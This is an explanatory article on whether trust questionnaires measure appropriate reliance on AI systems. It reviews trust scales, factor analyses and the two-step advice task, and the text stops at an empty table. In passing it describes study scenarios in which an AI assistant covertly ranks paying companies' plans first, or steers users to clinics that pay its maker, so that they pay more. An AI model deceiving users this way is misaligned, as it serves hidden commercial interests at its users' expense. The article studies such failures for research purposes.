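# Whether trust questionnaires show appropriate reliance on AI systems

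## What is the difference between trusting an AI system and relying on it well?

Trust in an AI system is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, which is cheap and works for almost any product. Reliance is harder to measure, because someone has to record what people do with the system's output and then find out whether the output was right. Because questionnaires are easier to use, researchers may want to substitute them for measures of reliance. Whether they can depends on a few distinctions, and one ordinary situation illustrates most of them.

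Suppose Ruth has a sore, slightly swollen calf two days after a long flight. The cause may be a strained muscle, which needs rest, or a blood clot, which needs a doctor the same day. She describes the leg to a chatbot and asks whether she should see someone. In a poll of 1,343 US adults by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 16% said they had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek medical care.

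### The basic terms

Ruth's trust is her attitude that the chatbot will help her reach her goal (a healthy leg, ideally without a wasted trip) when she can't be sure of the outcome and could be harmed. If she already knew the diagnosis, or if it made no difference to her, she would not need to trust the chatbot.

This attitude rests on beliefs. Perceived trustworthiness covers her beliefs about the chatbot's qualities, for example that it knows medicine or that it admits what it does not know. Perceived competence is narrower and refers to her judgement of how well it performs a given task. She may think it is excellent at explaining blood tests but poor at telling harmless calf pain from the dangerous kind.

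Ruth relies on the chatbot when she acts on its answer, for example by going back to bed because it said she probably had a strain. Asking it the question is also reliance, in the weaker sense of handing it a task. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong, so it depends on what is actually wrong with Ruth's leg, which she doesn't know. If she has a clot and stays in bed on the chatbot's advice, she has over-relied. If the chatbot correctly tells her to go to a clinic and she ignores the advice, she has under-relied.

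Trust alone doesn't determine whether someone relies on an AI system appropriately, as two cases from a medical experiment illustrate. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Three of the four groups consulted a language model first (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all well behind today's models). Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. If both had trusted the model equally and followed its advice, their trust scores would have been identical, but only the first would have relied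 on it appropriately.

An incident is an event in which an AI system's action or error causes harm, or could have, and people learn of it. Blame is the judgement that someone was at fault for it. Suppose the chatbot reassures Ruth and she ends up in hospital with a clot in her lung. She may think its answer delayed her treatment without thinking anyone was at fault. Or she may blame the company for selling the product without a proper warning, or herself for not ringing a nurse. Blame can change independently of perceived competence, since Ruth can blame the company and still think the chatbot gets most such questions right.

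### Lee and See's model

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, is the usual starting point for separating attitude from behaviour. It drew together research on autopilots, process plants and similar machinery, and the definition of trust above follows it. Earlier writers had variously called trust a belief, an intention or a behaviour. To resolve this, Lee and See used a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

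A person's trust in a system combines with other attitudes, such as their sense of their workload, the effort of using the system and its risk, to form an intention to rely on it or not. Circumstances can then prevent the person from acting on that intention. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Lee and See therefore say that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

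They single out self-confidence as especially important. In the experiments they review, operators who were confident in themselves and distrusted the controller tended to use manual control, while operators with little self-confidence tended to use the automation. In another study, a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

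Reliance also affects trust, because people can often observe what a machine does only while they are using it. This makes surveys harder to interpret. *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom* reports that people who trusted the tools' advice on where to seek care had 2.33 times the odds of using them (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 4.06). A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether trust led people to use the tools or using the tools led people to trust them.

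Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's real capabilities calibration. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. But trust that is well calibrated on average can still lead to bad individual decisions. If Ruth's chatbot is right about 80% of the time and she thinks so too, her trust is well calibrated, but she still doesn't know whether tonight's answer is right. Lee and See use two other terms for this finer kind of fit. Resolution is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment.

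### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The standard account of the beliefs behind the attitude of trust comes from research on people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, reviewed the many qualities that earlier authors had proposed as grounds for trusting someone and reduced them to three. Ability is the other party's skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which they seem to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means that they stick to principles which that person finds acceptable.

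The three grounds for trust can vary separately. Mayer and his co-authors give the example of a would-be mentor who is highly able and known for integrity but has no attachment to the junior employee. The employee may reasonably decide not to confess any mistakes to this person. They also distinguish these grounds from trust itself, which they define as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party. This willingness is a step closer to an intention than the attitude Lee and See call trust, so questionnaires built on the two definitions may not measure quite the same thing.

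To apply the scheme to machines, Lee and See translate ability into performance (what the system does), integrity into process (how it works) and benevolence into purpose (why its designers built it). Benevolence fits machines awkwardly. Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people may still attribute motives to it, particularly when it uses language. So when Ruth rates a chatbot's good intent, she may be rating the company that built it.

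### Reliance without trust, and trust without reliance

Suppose it is Saturday night, and Ruth has no regular doctor and cannot afford urgent care. She doubts that the chatbot knows much about leg problems, but she follows its advice because she has no other. Mayer and his co-authors described the same situation between colleagues, who can cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives. Of the people in the KFF poll who had used AI for health information, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. A student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought AI was terrible at maths but still depended on it at two in the morning.

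Ruth's sister, a vascular surgeon, thinks highly of the same chatbot and would say so on a questionnaire. But when her own calf swells up, she doesn't consult it, because she can examine the leg herself and book a scan. She trusts the chatbot more than Ruth does but relies on it less. Neither comparison shows which sister behaved sensibly. If the chatbot happened to be right, Ruth's reliance on it was appropriate, even though she complied grudgingly.

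People often cite survey figures as proof that many people act on AI advice they don't trust, but some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults from late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 33% trusted it, 34% distrusted it and the rest were neutral. In the same group, 14% said its advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider. These people could all have been among the 33% who trusted it, so the figures don't show that anyone acted on advice they distrusted. They do show that some people use AI for health information even though they distrust it.

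A finding from KFF is better evidence because it covers concern and use in the same people. Of the adults who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool, 65% were concerned about the privacy of that information. Only a quarter were very concerned, and worry about privacy is not the same as distrust of the medical advice. Still, the concerned users entered their information despite doubts about one aspect of the tool's trustworthiness.

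### Consistency and validity

Developers of questionnaires check them in several ways, and the easiest check is the least informative about behaviour. Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to the different items agree. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised items is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 0.87. Published advice on acceptable values ranges from 0.70 to 0.95, according to *Development of a Microsoft Excel tool for applying a factor retention criterion*, a paper on a patient-safety survey.

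A high alpha does not establish that the items measure one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items in two blocks of five, and the answers correlate at 0.6 within each block but not at all between blocks. The questionnaire measures two unrelated things, yet the average correlation over all 45 pairs of items is about 0.27 and alpha is 0.78, which many researchers would accept. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* states that internal consistency is necessary but not sufficient for showing that items share a single dimension.

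Construct validity is whether a questionnaire measures the concept it is meant to measure. Answers to ten questions about how polite and pleasant a chatbot is would probably correlate strongly with each other, but their total would not be a measure of trust, even if the questionnaire called it that.

Criterion validity is whether scores agree with some outside outcome. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, includes under this heading whether a score predicts real-world performance. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which presents a test of what people know about AI, checks construct and criterion validity differently. For construct validity, it tests for a correlation of at least 0.30 with established tests of the same or a related concept. For criterion validity, it tests whether people with a computer science background score higher, and whether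 scores predict results on a later quiz with a correlation of at least 0.40.

Passing one check is weak evidence that a questionnaire will pass another. *Assessing the parent–infant relationship*, a review of rating scales that clinicians use, found that developers typically reported adequate internal consistency, but only one scale earned a "sufficient" rating for criterion validity. A trust questionnaire may also have construct validity without criterion validity, meaning that it measures trust well but fails to predict behaviour. Even a perfect measure of trust would score the surgeon above Ruth, and so rank their reliance in the wrong order. Conversely, the question "Do you have a regular doctor?" might predict reliance on a chatbot quite well without measuring trust at all.

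### Can anyone trust an AI system at all?

Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" on the questionnaire. On a common view, trust between people is reliance plus something more, such as an expectation of goodwill or a belief that the other person has taken on an obligation. On this view, people can rely on a chatbot, as they rely on a shelf, but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill and takes on no obligations. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) takes this position. *Before and beyond trust*, by Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, argues that basing the public's relationship with medical AI on trust is at best ineffective, and turns to reliance instead. Even Mayer and his co-authors limited their definition of trust to parties the trusting person perceives as acting with volition.

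Defenders of trust in AI can reply that relying on someone's goodwill is not always trust, even between people. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. If goodwill does not explain trust between people, its absence in machines is a weak reason to rule out trusting them.

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, published in the 2026 volume of *Minds and Machines*, tries to avoid the dispute by treating reliance as the primary relation and trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees. The less a person monitors the system, and the more confident they are that it will succeed, the more trust their reliance involves. In his example, Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays, relies on it as appropriately as his colleagues do but trusts it less. Like them, he follows it when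 it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, but he also pores over the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and gets an engineer to build him a special interface.

This has the advantage of making trust something a researcher could partly observe. But Ruth's Saturday night is a hard case for it. She does not check the chatbot's answer because she has no means of checking it. Her low monitoring suggests high trust, while her low confidence suggests low trust. Ferrario acknowledges that the account of how people form this confidence needs more work and that nobody has yet tested the quantitative framework systematically.

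The dispute matters less for the use of questionnaires than one might expect. Someone who thinks that Ruth merely has confidence in a tool can relabel her trust score as a confidence score. Whether the score corresponds to what she does remains an open question.

### The two claims to test

People who treat trust scores as a sign of good use are making one of two claims, often without saying which. The weaker claim is that people with higher trust scores rely on the system more, either by using it more or by accepting more of its outputs. The stronger claim is that trust scores indicate appropriate reliance, which is how well someone follows correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

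Evidence for the modest claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for the ambitious one. Raees and Papangelis, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), describe trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as case-by-case discrimination (telling correct outputs from wrong ones), and note that the two can rise together when the system is highly accurate. If a chatbot is right in 90 cases out of 100, a user who accepts everything makes 90 correct decisions and looks like an excellent user, but has also accepted all ten wrong answers. This user has a strong acceptance tendency, a general readiness to go along with the system, but has shown no ability to discriminate.

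The same confusion can arise with sceptical users. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* compared laypeople's decisions about where to seek care with and without help. Participants often ignored incorrect recommendations, especially from ChatGPT, but this may be because they rejected a lot of advice, whether or not it was correct. ChatGPT's advice did not make their decisions more accurate overall, whereas a well-performing symptom-assessment app did.

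Lowering trust also does not automatically make people better judges of when to rely on an AI system. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks of using language models, and the rest only a generic disclaimer. The cards moderately lowered trust in the models for health information (by 0.45 standard deviations) but did not make participants more confident about deciding when to rely on them. Confidence is self-reported, so testing whether the cards improve reliance requires measuring behaviour, with correct and incorrect advice counted separately.

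## What do the common trust questionnaires measure?

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that identified 30 scales, as well as many single questions. The most widely used scale is a set of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Whether its score can indicate good use of an AI system depends first on what those statements cover.

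### The Jian scale, item by item

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The list below groups the statements by subject and gives each one's position in the questionnaire in brackets.

| Subject | Statements |
|---|---|
| Competence | The system is dependable (9). The system is reliable (10). |
| Honesty | The system has integrity (8). The system is deceptive (1). The system behaves in an underhanded manner (2). |
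| Harm | The system provides security (7). The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome (5). |
| Suspicion | I am wary of the system (4). I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output (3). |
| General trust | I am confident in the system (6). I can trust the system (11). |
| Familiarity | I am familiar with the system (12). |

Some of these placements are debatable. Someone rating a self-driving car may take "provides security" to mean protection in a crash, while someone rating a chatbot may take it to mean protection of their private data. The longer suspicion item covers intent, action and output, so a respondent who suspects only the output has no clear way to answer it. Familiarity isn't really a form of trust, since people can be familiar with a system they know to be useless.

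To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the five negative statements (a 6 becomes a 2, for example) and average all 12. This average mixes judgements of performance with moral judgements, and very different opinions can produce the same number.

Suppose Ruth, the woman with the swollen calf, thinks her chatbot is nearly always right about symptoms but suspects that it steers users towards clinics that pay the company. She gives 7 to "dependable" and "reliable", 2 to "has integrity", and 6 to "deceptive" and "underhanded", which become 2 after reversal. Her neighbour Tom thinks the chatbot is honest but bad at medicine. He gives 1 to "dependable" and "reliable", 6 to "has integrity", and 2 to "deceptive" and "underhanded", which become 6 after reversal. If both answer 4 to everything else, their scores both average exactly 4.

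Yet if their beliefs are correct, they should use the chatbot differently. Ruth should follow its advice about her leg but ignore its choice of clinic, while Tom shouldn't ask it about his leg at all. Real answers are rarely this lopsided, because people who think a system works well often think well of it in other ways too. But a researcher can't tell from a middling score alone whether people doubt the system's competence or its honesty.

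### Where the items came from

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a technical report for the US Air Force, describe how they developed the statements. Earlier questionnaires had followed each researcher's own theory of trust, and the team wanted one based on data. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped narrow a long list of candidate words to 96. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Thirty more compared the 30 words most strongly related to either, rating the similarity of all 435 possible pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky".

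A cluster analysis grouped these words by similarity, and the clusters for trust in machines became the 12 statements. "Deception", "lie", "phony", "cheat" and three similar words became "The system is deceptive", while "sneaky" alone became the statement about underhanded behaviour. The seven students had rated "familiarity" as unrelated to trust, and Jian and colleagues kept it only because earlier questionnaires had used it. The next group of raters, however, put it among the five words most closely related to trust in automated systems.

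This study carefully examined what English speakers associate with the word "trust", but nobody rated an actual system at any stage. According to an expert review in George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales, participants judged words, whereas the final scale consists of statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested those statements during development.

The same problem affects the report's best-known finding, that trust and distrust are opposites. Jian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between ratings of trust and ratings of distrust for automated systems, but this correlation is across words, not people. A word strongly related to trust, such as "honesty", is strongly negatively related to distrust, and the reverse is true of a word like "betray". The correlation therefore shows that the two terms have opposite meanings, but a person could still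 score high on both trust in a particular chatbot and distrust of it, just as someone can both love and hate their brother.

The scale may also skew answers toward positive ratings. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested the original version and reported this bias in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*. A company whose product averages 5 out of 7 therefore can't assume that users lean towards trust. Comparing two products on the same scale is safer, provided that the skew affects both equally.

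### One score or two?

Scharowski and colleagues tested the Jian scale on AI systems with a much larger sample. In their preregistered online experiment, 1,485 US adults each watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "AI" in place of "system", which gave 2,970 completed questionnaires.

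Scharowski and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, can account for the correlations among the items. If the 12 items measure a single thing, one factor should be enough. They compared a one-factor model with one that had a trust factor for the seven positive items and a distrust factor for the five negative ones.

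| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (improvement over a model with unrelated items) | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| RMSEA (error, allowing for the model's complexity) | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (typical gap between actual and predicted correlations) | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |

The one-factor model missed all three targets. The two-factor model did better on every measure but still missed the RMSEA target by a wide margin. Internal consistency was high for both the trust items (alpha = 0.94) and the distrust items (alpha = 0.88). The researchers therefore strongly advise against averaging all the items into one score and recommend separate scores for trust and distrust.

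There is other evidence for the split between trust and distrust. Their scores correlated at −0.70, so either one accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Participants' positive feelings while watching correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while their negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32). If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the correlations in each pair would have opposite signs but be nearly equal in size.

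A single trust score can also hide practical differences between users. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have little reason to trust or distrust it, while someone who has caught it inventing references may have little trust and plenty of distrust. The two can get similar scores, although the newcomer may need information and the disappointed user may need a better product. Scharowski and colleagues also describe a user with both high trust and high distrust, who has learnt that a chatbot writes good poems but can't be relied on for scientific literature. This user may be the best calibrated of all, but a single average would put them in the middle of the scale.

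However, the two factors may partly reflect wording. All the trust items on the scale are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively, and some people answer negative statements differently whatever the subject, for instance because they read them less carefully. Researchers have found such spurious factors in questionnaires about software usability and website design. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, while usability researchers had no such reasons for separating their factors.

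One item offers a rough check of whether people's answers follow the subject of the statements or their wording. "Has integrity" means nearly the opposite of "is deceptive", so if answers followed the subject, the two should belong to the same factor. In a 2024 version of the paper, Scharowski and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis, which groups items using only people's answers. It placed "has integrity" with "reliable" and "dependable", and "deceptive" with "underhanded". "I am wary" belonged about equally to both groups. One would expect this grouping if wording mattered a lot, but a real divide between trust and distrust would also produce it.

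Either way, scoring trust and distrust separately doesn't solve the problem of Ruth and Tom. The trust score still mixes reliability with integrity, and the distrust score still mixes deceit with harm. The experiment couldn't have revealed much about this mixing, because its videos varied whether the systems worked but not whether they were honest.

### The case for calling the scale valid

McGrath and colleagues did vary honesty, and they judged the scale more favourably. In their first study, 270 US adults each read a short story in which a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan performed either well or badly. In the second study, another 270 people read about systems with high or low integrity, with a flight-booking app in place of the medical one.

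In the low-performance version of the phone-plan story, for example, the reader took the assistant's top recommendation and found that the plan had poor reception and too little data, with six months left on the contract. In the low-integrity version, the assistant put plans from paying companies at the top without saying so, and the reader ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary.

Trust scores were much lower after both kinds of failure. For the phone assistant, average trust was 5.03 after good performance and 3.38 after bad performance. In the integrity study, it was 5.09 for the honest assistant and 2.83 for the dishonest one. The gaps were at least 1.5 standard deviations for every product in both studies, which is very large for psychology.

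McGrath and colleagues have several further reasons for calling the scale valid:

- The 12 items had an alpha of 0.94 in both studies. Like Scharowski and colleagues, they found two factors, but they think this level of consistency suggests that all the items measure something similar.
- People with a general tendency to trust machines mostly gave higher scores, at least when the system in the story had behaved well. A general tendency to trust other people made little difference, so the scale doesn't simply pick out trusting personalities.
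- Scores predicted whether people intended to use the system, even after allowing for age, gender, education, general trust in machines and people, and which version of the story they had read. In the performance study, these other variables explained 42% of the variation in intentions towards the phone assistant. Adding the trust score raised this to 73%.

This last result is the most important because it shows that, among people who had read the same story, those with higher trust scores were more willing to follow the system. A questionnaire that measured only whether the system in the story was good or bad couldn't have detected that difference. This result and the large effects of the stories make it unlikely that the scale measures only noise. The scale seems adequate for finding out whether a change to a product affected people's general attitude towards it.

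But the outcome was intention, not behaviour. Participants rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" but never received a recommendation from a system. This tests the link between attitude and intention in Lee and See's chain from beliefs to behaviour, but leaves out the last step, from intention to behaviour. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions, and call for studies of actual behaviour.

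The test was also easier to pass than it looks. Someone who has just agreed that "I can trust the AI assistant" would be rather inconsistent if, a minute later, they denied on another seven-point scale that they would follow its recommendation. Some questionnaires include reliance in the trust scale itself. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a scale with two questions, one about whether you trust the machine and the other about whether you are prepared to rely on it. A correlation between such a scale and intentions to rely would be close to circular, because both include the intention to rely.

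The stories also could not show whether anyone's reliance was appropriate, because willingness to follow the phone assistant is sensible only if its next recommendation is good, and there was no next recommendation to judge.

### A short form without moral items

Twelve questions are too many to ask every few minutes while someone works with an AI system, so McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version. They chose the items that did best on several statistics, including correlation with the rest of the scale and with people's intentions to follow the system. The short version contains the two general trust items (confidence and trust) and the competence item about reliability, but no item about honesty.

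Scores on the short form fall when an assistant is dishonest, not only when it performs badly. In a new sample of 180 people, the average score was 5.30 for the honest phone assistant and 2.92 for the dishonest one, a slightly bigger drop than on the full scale. In a separate sample of 182, the average fell from 5.22 to 2.66 when the assistant performed badly. Because the two failures produced nearly the same score, a researcher who saw only an average of about 3 could not tell which had occurred.

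McGrath and colleagues count this as a strength, because the short form detects breaches of integrity as well as the long one does. That's fair if the form is used to measure overall trust, but it's a serious weakness if the form is used to measure perceived competence. The three answers were almost interchangeable (alpha was 0.97), so people very probably rated the dishonest assistant lower on "reliable" as well as on "I can trust".

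Bad advice could explain at least part of this. The dishonest assistant also left the reader paying too much, and someone who wants the cheapest suitable plan may reasonably call such an assistant unreliable. The stories don't show how people would rate a dishonest assistant that happened to recommend the right plan. They do suggest that moral judgements can affect the score even when the moral items are left out, and blame after an incident could affect it in the same way.

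Choosing items partly for their correlation with intentions makes the short form likely to predict intentions. It did so in the new samples too, which shows that the first result wasn't due to chance. But this method favours questions that resemble "Would you follow it?" over questions about why people would follow it.

### When two trust scales disagree

A researcher's choice of scale would matter little if every scale measured the same attitude. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) tested whether two of them do in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*. They compared the Jian scale with one that Chancey, a co-author of the comparison, published with colleagues in 2017. The Chancey scale follows Lee and See's division of trust into performance, process and purpose.

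The data came from four earlier experiments with 129 students in total, who did several tasks at once in a simple flight simulator. An imperfect automated system warned them when a gauge needed attention. The students had filled in both scales, so the researchers could check whether those who scored high on one also scored high on the other.

The Jian and Chancey scales were weakly related. The Jian scale's trust items predicted all three parts of the Chancey scale, with small to medium effects, but its distrust items predicted none of them. Yamani and colleagues conclude that the two scales probably measure different constructs.

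In one of the experiments, students who had three tasks instead of two reported more trust on the Jian scale, while the Chancey scale showed no difference. In another, a harder task lowered trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. Two laboratories could therefore run the same experiment with different trust questionnaires and publish contradictory conclusions, even if neither made a mistake.

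Other scales agree much better. In the 2024 version of their paper, Scharowski and colleagues also gave participants an eight-item questionnaire written for AI, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with the trust items of the Jian scale. This may be partly because their participants saw either a chatbot that was always right or one that couldn't compare 50 with 5,000, and almost any favourable statement will get higher ratings for the good one. The simulator experiments compared conditions that differed less, such as an easier and a harder task, which left more room for the scales to diverge. Most product decisions, such as whether to reword a warning, also involve smaller differences.

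The study by Yamani and colleagues is small, and its warning system was far simpler than a chatbot, so its exact correlations may not hold for chatbots. But it is a reason to check whether trust scales agree. A review that pools results from several questionnaires as measures of "trust" may be averaging different quantities. Similarly, if trust predicts reliance when measured on one scale, it may not when measured on another.

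### Scales with separate parts

Some questionnaires score the different judgements separately. The best known is Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which they developed for robots. Respondents rate how well a series of words describes the robot. Words such as "reliable" and "capable" count towards a score for performance trust, and words such as "sincere" and "ethical" count towards a score for moral trust. Respondents can also mark a word as not applicable to the robot. Without this option, a low sincerity rating for a car's braking system might only mean that the respondent thinks the word doesn't apply. The Jian scale doesn't offer this option for its item "The system has integrity".

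Choung and colleagues found a similar division for AI technologies, with two dimensions of trust in answers from a large US sample. Functionality trust covers whether the technology works well and is reliable, and human-like trust covers whether it is honest and cares about its users. Functionality trust had the larger overall effect on people's intention to use the technology.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, describes a 19-item questionnaire with separate parts for trust itself and for each of its possible grounds: reliability and competence, familiarity, understanding, and the developers' intentions. Asking about the developers' intentions also avoids asking whether a program has good intentions. Other questionnaires are designed for particular uses, such as TAIGHA for AI-generated health advice.

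Ruth and Tom would no longer look alike on any of the scales that separate performance from morals, because she would score high on performance and low on morals, and he would do the opposite. A researcher could then test which score is associated with following the chatbot's medical advice and which with following its choice of clinic.

Separate headings don't guarantee that people judge each quality separately, though. If people call a dishonest assistant unreliable, as they seem to have done in the McGrath study, its performance score will also fall after a moral failing. To measure this overlap, researchers would need to vary competence and honesty independently and check that each score responds mainly to the quality it is meant to measure. Many studies also lose the benefit of separate scores by reporting one overall average, which even a 19-item questionnaire with five parts allows.

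### Trust, or beliefs about trustworthiness?

A more basic objection applies even to the scales with separate parts. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and both from trust. On this view, most trust scales measure perceived trustworthiness, because most of their items are about the system's qualities. Scharowski and colleagues similarly note that some questionnaires cover a system's capability and benevolence "rather than trust itself".

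Seven of the Jian scale's 12 statements describe the system ("reliable", "deceptive" and so on), only four describe the respondent's own confidence, trust, wariness or suspicion, and one is about familiarity. None mentions a goal that the respondent wants to reach or anything they could lose, although Lee and See's definition of trust includes both uncertainty and vulnerability. The situations that respondents rate often lack these elements too. In Scharowski and colleagues' scene with the good chatbot, the conversation was about mice and elephants. Participants could form an opinion of the chatbot but had nothing to entrust to it, and they rated the scene's risk at 8 out of 100 on average.

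Both Mayer et al. and Lee and See hold, however, that trust rests on these beliefs. If beliefs about a system are the main cause of trust in it, measuring those beliefs is a reasonable way to measure trust. The data so far fit this view. In the final analysis by Scharowski et al., "reliable" and "I can trust the AI" were almost equally good indicators of the trust factor (loadings of 0.96 and 0.95 out of a maximum of 1), so participants hardly distinguished the belief from the attitude.

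This reply works only if people's trust in a system depends on nothing besides their beliefs about it, but trust can also depend on the stakes. Ruth might think that her chatbot is right about 80% of the time on medical questions, and let it decide whether a rash needs cream. She may hold the same belief when the question is about a possible blood clot, and still be unwilling to leave the decision to it. Her ratings of "reliable", "dependable" and "has integrity" would be the same in both cases, but her trust, and probably her reliance, would differ.

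For judging how well people use AI, one advantage of measuring their beliefs rather than their trust is that researchers can check whether the beliefs are correct. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a scale on which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. If Ruth estimates that her chatbot is right 80% of the time, a researcher can compare her estimate with how often it is right. A researcher can't check a rating of 5 out of 7 for "I can trust the system" in a comparable way.

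## How is appropriate reliance measured in behaviour?

To judge how well Ruth uses her chatbot, a researcher needs to know the right answer to each question she asks it, what she would have decided alone, what the chatbot advised, and what she decided in the end. The two-step task records the other three. The participant decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision, which may repeat the first one.

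Psychologists developed this procedure to study how people take advice from other people. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used it with 200 people who tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant classified a review, saw the AI's classification, and could then change their answer. The AI classified 86% of reviews correctly overall, but the researchers picked a set of 16 in which it got half wrong. In a more typical set of 16, each participant would have seen only two or three errors.

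### Eight combinations, three sets of labels

In a yes-or-no task, the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis, distinguishes three views of what to call them. The table's last column gives invented counts for Ruth, who decided in 100 written cases of calf pain whether the patient needed a doctor the same day.

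| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Ruth's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
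| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 60 |

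Researchers who take the traditional view compare only the advice with the final decision. In ten cases, Ruth and the chatbot made the same mistake and she stuck to it. These researchers would count all ten as over-reliance, although she had reached the wrong answer before seeing any advice.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view to avoid this, and it covers only cases where the first decision and the advice differ. If the first decision, the advice and the final decision are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If someone drops an answer that the AI confirmed, they are relying on neither. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) follows the same rule in a study where 46 people tried to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart.

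The dominance view, which the review traces to Cabitza and colleagues, sorts all eight combinations by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Its terms are easy to misread, since "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to correct advice, which a good user should do.

Leaving out the cases of agreement means that each person's score rests on only a few reviews. Schemmer's participants were right about 55% of the reviews at first, so each was probably wrong on about four of the eight reviews where the AI was right. A single switch changes such a person's RAIR by about 25 percentage points. This hardly matters when comparing the averages of two large groups, but it makes the score unreliable for ranking individuals or for correlating with their questionnaire answers.

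The omission can also hide harm. If Ruth wrongly suspects a strain and the chatbot agrees, she may drop her plan to ring a nurse. The chatbot has then contributed to her mistake, but the case doesn't count towards RAIR or RSR.

### The formulas

Ruth's first answer was right in 70 of the 100 cases, and the chatbot's advice was right in 80. Her first answer differed from the advice in 30 cases. The table shows the main formulas applied to her counts and how many of the 22 studies in the review used each measure.

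| Measure | Formula | Ruth's result | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
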